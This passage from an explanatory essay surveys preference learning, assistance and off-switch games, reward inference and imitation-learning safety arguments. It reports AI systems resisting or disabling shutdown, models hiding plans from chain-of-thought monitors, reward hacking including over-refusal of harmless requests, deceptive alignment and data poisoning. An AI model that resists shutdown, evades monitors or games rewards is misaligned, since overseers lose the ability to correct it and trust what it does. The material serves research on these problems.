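Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and beats C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most raters think A is the best. If C had not been in the data, A would have come first. The reward model has failed to choose the option that wins every head-to-head contest, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as one of the faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

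Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended that B was the worst answer, its average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' reply is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a comparison that A wins is

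$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A 60–40 split fits a mean difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. A single pair can't show which is right, but comparisons with other answers can. A divisive answer sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones, whereas a mediocre answer that everyone judges alike does neither.

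They tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They did not give the reward model the criterion used for each pair. The method detected the mixture. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together.

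The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A second version of the method, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, did worse at first, at 32.1%. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores brought this down to 13.4%, because a harmful answer gets high scores for helpfulness but very low ones for harmlessness. With this change, the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested the reward models only on ready-made answers and did not use them to train a chatbot.

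A developer who learns where raters disagree still has to decide whose preferences to follow. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality can't suit everyone. Judging answers by their lowest scores lets any group that strongly objects veto an answer. This makes sense for instructions on building a weapon. But every substantial answer to a question about religion will offend someone, so this method would favour an answer that says almost nothing.

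## Assistance games

A chatbot that learned from comparisons aims for a high score from the reward model, even where the score is wrong. In an assistance game, the machine's reward is whatever the person really wants, which the machine doesn't know and has to learn about while it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the usual mathematical form of the idea, which has the same name as the paper. Stuart Russell, a co-author, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that such games could form the core of a way to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

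"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a robot that watches a woman in the morning and infers that she wants coffee. If the robot adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it is rewarded when she gets coffee. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that she makes coffee as if nobody were learning from her, which rules out her teaching the robot by explaining, pointing things out or answering its questions.

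### The parts of the game

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, and the following parts:

- a set of states $s$, and a set of actions for each player, $a^H$ for the person and $a^R$ for the machine
- transition probabilities, which depend on both players' actions
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for what the person wants
- starting probabilities for the first state and for $\theta$, which both players know
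- a discount rate $\gamma$

The person knows $\theta$ and the machine doesn't. In each round, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The machine starts with the probabilities for $\theta$ and updates them after each of the person's actions:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is a model of how a person who wanted $\theta$ would act. The designer still has to supply this model, because the machine can't tell a person's goals from her mistakes by her choices alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible if the machine considers only the present state and these probabilities, not the whole history.

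### Why a person would teach

In the researchers' main example, a person and a machine take one turn each. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The machine initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If $\theta$ is 0.51, she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two of them, worth 1.02. A machine that assumed she was choosing as if alone would conclude only that $\theta$ was between 0.5 and 1. It would plan for the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

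Copying a person who is teaching can therefore be a mistake. To show a robot what to do when the coffee pot has been on the hotplate too long, the teacher has to leave it there, and a robot that copied her would routinely do the same. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games (2021)* adds that good partners may need to do entirely different tasks. If one person is cooking, the other can help by laying the table.

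Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching on a grid with 500 reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose a path to inform the robot visited other good places too, and the robot then did better on every measure. The robot learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately error-prone. If it assumed the demonstrator chose perfectly, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the robot couldn't tell them apart.

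Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the solutions to larger games, too, the person teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. Both players have to understand the teaching in the same way. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

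### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a machine has a reason to let a person turn it off. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It can bypass her and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to her.

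Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the average result is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If it waits, an informed person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. Waiting is better by 4, although the robot expects the action to do good. In general, the advantage of waiting is

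$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$.

Waiting helps because her decision depends on $U$. If lightning disabled the robot 40% of the time regardless of its plan, waiting would be worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, and the robot would do better to act at once.

Her mistakes reduce the advantage, and so does the robot's confidence. If the action is good with probability $p$, which is at least one half, and she decides wrongly with probability $e$, the advantage is $10(1-p-e)$:

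| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, she never errs | Waiting, she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The robot should wait for a person's decision only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

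For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules the robot})$$

where $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The last term is what the robot would lose if her decision were as random as lightning. With the same mean and spread as in the first example, and a person who never errs, the two terms are about 3.8 and 0.8, so waiting is better by 3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

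A designer can't make a robot safe just by making it very uncertain. The researchers found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable the off switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

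The person may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers this case. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), that paper shows that private information can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist shutdown. If the robot has evidence, which the person can't see, that a frightening plan is safe, her caution affects its calculation in the same way an error would.

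### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games on small grids with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, the block-building video game. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The building space has 1,100 positions, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose one for a mistake.

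PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, produced an assistant that built 0% of the house on average. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best variation reached 7%, partly because it rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the person from building.

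The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level at Go and chess by playing against itself. One network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward is still to come. A search then uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of actions. The network represents its uncertainty about the goal with 11,000 probabilities, ten for each position, instead of one for every possible goal. Working with the same simulated person as the PPO assistant, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house.

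The simulated person had to behave like a real one, so the researchers compared eight models of human players. Some chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these, which approximated Boltzmann-rational choice, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Behaviour cloning on 18 recorded sessions predicted people's actions much better, but its errors compounded, and after 20 minutes the best cloned models had finished only 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. A combination of cloning and planning matched people's speed most closely and generally led to the best assistants. Assistants trained with purely reward-driven models were the worst.

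Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two imitators. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other started from this model and learned to copy an expert human assistant. The figures are averages for a simulated person, who finished about 90% of the house in every case:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share the assistant built |
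|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, 16 people each built the same house four times after a practice round: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

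This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a task with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the copying assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human assistant, while AssistanceZero practised extensively in simulation. The researchers didn't test RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The simulator also had the exact blueprint during training and could score every block correctly, which is rarely possible outside a game.

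### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot in the same way. The actions are messages, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, and another reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way would gain by asking questions but not by fooling only the user. But the judge's score is again a proxy, so the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge.

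Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the idea without further training. Their method, REVOIR, decides whether a language-model assistant should ask a question:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each possible question, the method simulates the user's answers and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be after each one.
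3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. The assistant asks if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting now.

For example, suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Acting on the right one is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. If asking a question reduces the value by 1, asking is worth 9 and acting on the more likely meaning is worth 6, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong action afterwards, and doing so reduces the value by 2, acting is worth $10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 9.2$, so the assistant should act.

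On ADAPT, a set of simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant fine-tuned to ask questions. REVOIR also asked only about a fifth as many questions. General reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users in these tests. The assistant's model of the user differed from the one that simulated the user, which makes the test fairer, but real people may still answer differently.

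Other researchers are working on this gap. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users whose hidden goals come from real chatbot conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites a finding that training with fine-tuned simulators produces better assistants than training with prompted ones, which fits the Minecraft result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trains with simulated users, but it tests the assistants on people and measures how much effort the assistants' questions require of them.

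### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

An off switch is most valuable when something else has gone wrong, which may include the machine's model of what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine with a faulty model can lose its incentive to obey. In the paper's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about $\theta$.

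An order to shut down doesn't help, because the machine allows for different values of $\theta$ but not for an error in the formula. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the person's maximum possible gain of 2 points.

If a programmer forces the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the shutdown button works, it will. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

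One reply is to include programming errors among the things the machine is uncertain about. This would fix the misplaced sign, but Carey objects that a designer would have to foresee every error that could matter, and that exact reasoning about all of them is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. He thinks this could be compatible with assistance games.

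*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives the machine separate reward functions for safety, including one for keeping the off switch working. According to *The Oversight Game*, these safety rewards take strict priority over the task and don't depend on uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to serve a person's interests. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, so an assistance game describes a goal that developers would still have to instil.

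### The cost of a solution

Solving an assistance game exactly means planning for everything the machine might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the two-player game to a problem with a single decision-maker, which is much easier but still hard. Malik and colleagues cut the computation by a further exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is rational. Exact planning is still infeasible for conversation, so REVOIR plans only a step or so ahead.

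*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who must learn to communicate by watching each other over many rounds. Its efficient algorithms guarantee the players, in the long run, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the reward of the best pair of policies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so approximate methods may do much better on particular tasks, as AssistanceZero did without a guarantee.

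### More than one person

The standard game has one person, but most machines affect several people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot maximises the combined reward of a group whose members may have competing aims. They compare this to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that work well even when people act in their own interest.

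Suppose a machine controls the heating for two flatmates. Anna would gain 3 points from a warmer room and Ben would lose 2, so the machine should turn the heating up. Ben can prevent this by behaving as if he would lose 10. A single person has no such reason to mislead a machine that shares her reward. The off-switch argument is also weaker with two people, because Ben switching the machine off shows that the plan is bad for him, but not that it is bad for the two of them together.

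A developer could avoid the conflict by building an assistant for one user, as in Minecraft, but that user's requests can still affect other people. Alternatively, the machine could treat $\theta$ as what everyone wants and learn about each person separately. Somebody would still have to decide how much a point for Anna counts against a point for Ben, because that cannot be learned from either flatmate's behaviour.

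## Whether the alternatives are easier to inspect or safer than imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning, preference learning and assistance games all estimate what people want, whereas an imitator only estimates what they would do. In principle, someone could read an estimate of what people want and correct it before a machine acted on it. Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi routes had 22 weights, which were easy to read. Most reward functions since then have been neural networks, which are as opaque as the policies they train. Several groups are now trying to make these reward functions readable.

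### Reward functions as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward function as a Python program. It works from demonstrations as follows:

1. The language model reads some of the expert's behaviour and some random behaviour, and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. A search program measures how well each function separates the expert's states from the others. It shows the language model the states that a function scored wrongly, asks for a corrected version and keeps the best functions.
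3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best function. The policy's attempts can then join the negative examples for another round of search.

The researchers tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, with eight demonstrations per task from a scripted expert. They compared it with GAIL, an older method that trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as the reward. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. Policies trained on each kind of reward succeeded at these rates:

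| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks with one reward function | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE can beat the true reward because the true reward comes only at the end of a task, while GRACE's functions can also give points for progress. The comparison with GAIL is less fair than it looks because GRACE's functions received the grid as a list of labelled objects and colours, while GAIL's network received images.

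GRACE's reward functions separated expert states from the others perfectly on held-out data for every BabyAI task, including the matching-door task, where the policy succeeded only 35% of the time. A reward function can therefore pass this test and still train a poor policy.

The code makes some mistakes easy to find. An early version of one function gave the maximum score when the target object disappeared from view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version required the agent to face the target. Another function, which GRACE inferred from recordings of people setting timers on a phone, searches the user's request for digits and defaults to 60 seconds if there are none, as in "six hours". A programmer could spot this error in a few minutes, whereas the same error in a neural network might go unnoticed until a user got the wrong timer.

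Other code can be read but is hard to interpret. GRACE's published reward for a simulated hopping robot adds up numbered entries in the robot's state without indicating what any of them measures. A comment describes one line as a bonus when the first entry is negative, but the line adds twice that entry to the reward, which lowers it. Policies trained on GRACE's hopping rewards nevertheless earned about 2,100 points, compared with 2,212 for the true reward.

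Sapora and colleagues also report that GRACE often ignored the order in which the expert opened two doors. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping the balls without checking where they landed. A counterexample fixes either error, but someone has to know that the order or the place matters. Code is also poorly suited to images, since it is hard to write a rule that recognises a cat. The researchers suggest letting the code call a trained image classifier, but this would bring back a part that nobody can read.

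### A range of possible objectives

Writing down what a chatbot's training rewarded is even harder. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer the reward from a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They assume that the later answer usually has the higher reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the model uses to represent a text. Many sets of weights fit the same answers, so the method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it with five batches of data in turn.

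To check the results against a known objective, the researchers trained small and medium-sized models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The inferred reward picked the later of two answers 75.2% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. On a second task, helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both models.

The uncertainty also helped identify outputs affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had inserted into some prompts. Given one affected output and one clean one, disagreement among the plausible reward functions ranked the two correctly about 87% of the time, while the toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance.

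They also trained new policies on the inferred reward. When trained on the estimate from the first batch alone, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With later estimates, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained directly on the classifier. Training on a poorly identified reward can therefore produce worse behaviour than the behaviour from which the reward was inferred.

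A narrow range of reward functions may not include the correct one. A version that did all its inference in a single round had a far wider range but chose between pairs about as accurately, at 76.0%. If the true objective isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, more data could narrow the range around a wrong answer. The weights are also hard to interpret because they apply to the model's internal numbers, not to named qualities such as politeness. The tests covered only continuations of about 20 tokens and used automatic classifiers in place of human judgement.

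### Finding what a model exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use an inferred reward to look for reward hacking. They give a network one answer from the model after reinforcement learning and four from the model before it, all to the same prompt. The network learns a score $R$ for each answer, and the probability it assigns to answer $i$ being the later one is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

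If all five answers score the same, each gets 20%. If one scores 2 points higher than the others, it gets 65%. After training on about 50,000 such comparisons, $R$ describes what reinforcement learning made more common.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the score into features, each of which raises or lowers it. The researchers flag any feature whose contribution on known examples of hacking is at least two standard deviations above its average. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats. For a model that refused too many requests, they found 19, including ones for stock refusals and hedging.

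The inferred rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 for five reward models. In pairs of one hacked and one normal answer, the flagged features identified the hacked one 86–91% of the time, compared with 68–72% for the score the model was trained on. The abstract gives a precision above 90%, but the results tables don't report precision.

The researchers then retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is the best evidence so far that an inferred objective can help developers correct a language model. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of. It also relies on sparse autoencoders, which have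 known weaknesses.

Beigi and colleagues directly compared these methods with imitation. They trained new models to reproduce the behaviour of the model trained with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 judge the outputs, where 50% would mean equal quality. Plain imitation won 38.5% of comparisons, training on the inferred reward won 48.1%, and DPO won 49.6%. The imitation model learned only from the later model's answers, while the other two methods also used the earlier model's answers as a contrast. Some of the difference may come from that extra information.

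### When the policy pursues something else

A developer can inspect a readable reward function to see what training rewarded, but the trained policy may still pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still avoid the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal.

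The reward function in this experiment was simple and correct. It gave the agent points for getting the coin, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Inferring a reward from the agent's play in training would not have helped either, because "get the coin" and "go to the right" explain that play equally well. The same ambiguity arose with ALVINN's road and ditch, and it affects reinforcement learning as much as imitation.

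The gap is smaller for a machine that uses its reward function to choose each action. The cautious planners in inverse reward design compare routes by their scores, so an engineer who corrects the reward for lava changes the robot's next route. Most large reinforcement learning systems instead use the reward to train a policy network, which no longer needs the reward function once training ends. To correct the policy, the developer has to retrain the network and test it again.

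### Reasoning in human language

Imitation may make models easier to inspect than the alternatives do. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because the models first learned by copying human text, this reasoning is usually in a language that people can read. A person or another model can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to fake a test result.

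*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that models' written reasoning offers a valuable opportunity for monitoring. On a hard task, a model may have to write down intermediate steps because it can't do all the work internally, and a monitor can then read them. Gizmodo reports that the paper, co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, also called the opportunity "fragile".

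Reinforcement learning is one reason for the fragility. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning is clear or unreadable, so it doesn't encourage clarity. Penalising suspicious reasoning could make matters worse, because a model could avoid the penalty by leaving its plan out of the text instead of changing the plan, just as an agent rated on its log can hide error messages.

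Even without that pressure, a model's written explanation may not give the real reason for its decision. People often make up reasons afterwards, and a model that copies their writing can learn to do the same. Written reasoning is therefore evidence about a decision, but not a complete record of the computation behind it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a safety overview. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It said the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning in unrelated text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions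 in OpenAI's tests.

A model can behave better on average and still be harder to check. For example, suppose 1% of a model's tasks involve a harmful plan. If a monitor catches 95% of these plans and never raises a false alarm, a task that passes has a 0.05% chance of involving one. If the monitor catches only 70%, the chance is 0.3%, six times as high.

Astra's architecture is also new, so it is hard to tell from Astra whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less readable. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times, allowing more reasoning to happen without appearing in the text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard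 for monitorability.

A model's written reasoning may show why it gave one answer, while an inferred reward function summarises what its training favoured across many answers. A developer would want both, but neither is yet reliable enough to replace testing.

### The argument that imitators are safe

Being easy to inspect is not the same as being safe. An opaque system could still be harmless if it did only what ordinary people do. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make this case for the most extreme risk, human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

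- No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction.
- An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

An AI trained to imitate people would be doing so very badly if it took over the world and let humanity die out. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person, so Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should carefully explain how training would fail so badly. They examine six such explanations.

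The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that a subroutine making these choices would have accurate prediction as its goal and might seize resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would need to believe that its choices affect the outside world. In its experience, its choices have only affected a computation that ends when the prediction is ready. A model of the world limited to that computation is simpler than one that includes the outside world and fits the evidence just as well, so the subroutine has no reason to try to affect anything outside the computation.

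Yudkowsky also argues that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that simulating a plan doesn't carry it out. If an imitator works out which emails a factory manager would send, nothing happens until somebody sends them. The imitator also needs only human planning, which is often lazy and rarely involves taking over the world to guarantee a result.

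The most developed objection adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A subroutine with its own goal might imitate people perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the network would still need another part to do the imitating. During training, the scheming part would only ever approve that part's output, and a constant could do the same. Further training should therefore gradually remove the scheming part or use its weights for something more useful. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built and is harder to make when the two parts share weights.

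Cohen and Hutter's other replies rely mostly on simplicity or on the data. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal" might be a simpler rule to learn than "achieve it as a person would". They answer that the two rules are easy to tell apart using the whole record of human behaviour. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that infers it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that really worked, so a good imitation of a human author couldn't either. Paul Christiano proposed that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its data come from simulated beings who plan to insert well-timed errors. They consider this hypothesis far more complicated than the one that the data come from people.

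These replies make a takeover by a pure imitator look unlikely, but they don't show how closely a real system imitates people. If a system departs from human behaviour in one situation in ten million, a test on a million random situations has less than a 10% chance of including such a case. These rare errors matter mainly if something other than chance produces them, because a random error is very unlikely to amount to a workable plan.

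### Web authors and later training

Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator of human behaviour, but a language model imitates everything in its training data, including planted text. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents among billions can install a hidden behaviour, and a model that displays it is imitating its data correctly. The web also contains text by extremists and by earlier AI systems. "Very few people" would accept extinction, but a prompt can make a model write as one of those few would. Premises about human beings don't apply when the demonstrator is another AI system.

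Cohen and Hutter reply to Branwen that a model that writes like an extremist would still have only a human extremist's ability. This protection is weaker if the model combines the knowledge of many authors or filters out their independent mistakes, as the chess network did at low temperature. Developers can also run many copies at once, and much faster than a person thinks. The copies might then do something together that no person has ever done, even if a person could take each individual action.

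Reinforcement learning after imitation is a more serious problem for applying the argument to current systems, because the penalty for drift may not keep a model close to human behaviour, even if the model starts as an excellent imitation of a person. Suppose the imitator would take a certain action once in a million times, and the reward model scores this action 2 points above every other action. If the penalty's strength $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that action by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and so takes it 99.8% of the time.

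Reinforcement learning also weakens the reply about subroutines. An agent that runs programs and reads the results gets direct evidence that its outputs affect the world outside its own computation.

This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's warning that reinforcement learners and other long-term planners are dangerous because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than to imitate people. They want regulators to restrict such planners but not imitators. Leading language models fall between the two groups. Training a chatbot on ratings of single answers optimises it only over a short span, while training an agent on tasks that last hours brings it closer to the planners Cohen and Hutter warn about.

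The same reasoning counts against some of the alternatives to imitation. A machine that infers a reward function and optimises it has a goal that people may be able to read, but its behaviour is no longer tied to what people do. If the inferred reward is wrong, optimisation can exploit the error, as it did when Bou and colleagues' model began producing fragments of text. An imitator of their non-toxic model would have had coherent text to copy.

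### Human goals in a machine

Stuart Russell, by contrast, has argued in public talks that training a system to imitate people may give it human-like goals, because goals drive much of what people write and do. A network may learn to predict persuasive letters partly by acquiring something like the writer's aim of persuading. Russell objects that such aims can be acceptable in a person but not in a machine. People want money, influence and their own survival, and a machine that pursued these for itself would compete with them.

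Assistance games avoid this by rewarding the machine for helping a person achieve their goals, as in the coffee example, rather than for adopting those goals as its own. A system trained only by imitation has no reason to make this distinction, because the recordings show only people acting on their own wishes and duties.

Cohen and Hutter could accept much of this. Their argument allows for an imitator that lies, flatters or seeks promotion, since people do all of these without causing human extinction. Russell is also concerned about machines that manipulate people or gain power over them. He and Cohen and Hutter disagree mainly about whether ordinary human motives remain harmless in a system that knows more than any person, works faster and runs as many copies.

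It is also uncertain whether imitation instils goals at all. A model can predict an ambitious character's next words without being ambitious, just as a novelist can write them. The experiments on broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning suggest that training can make a model adopt one such character much more often, but not that the model then pursues that character's aims consistently over time. To find out, researchers would have to test whether a model keeps working towards the same end when the prompt, the task and the character change.
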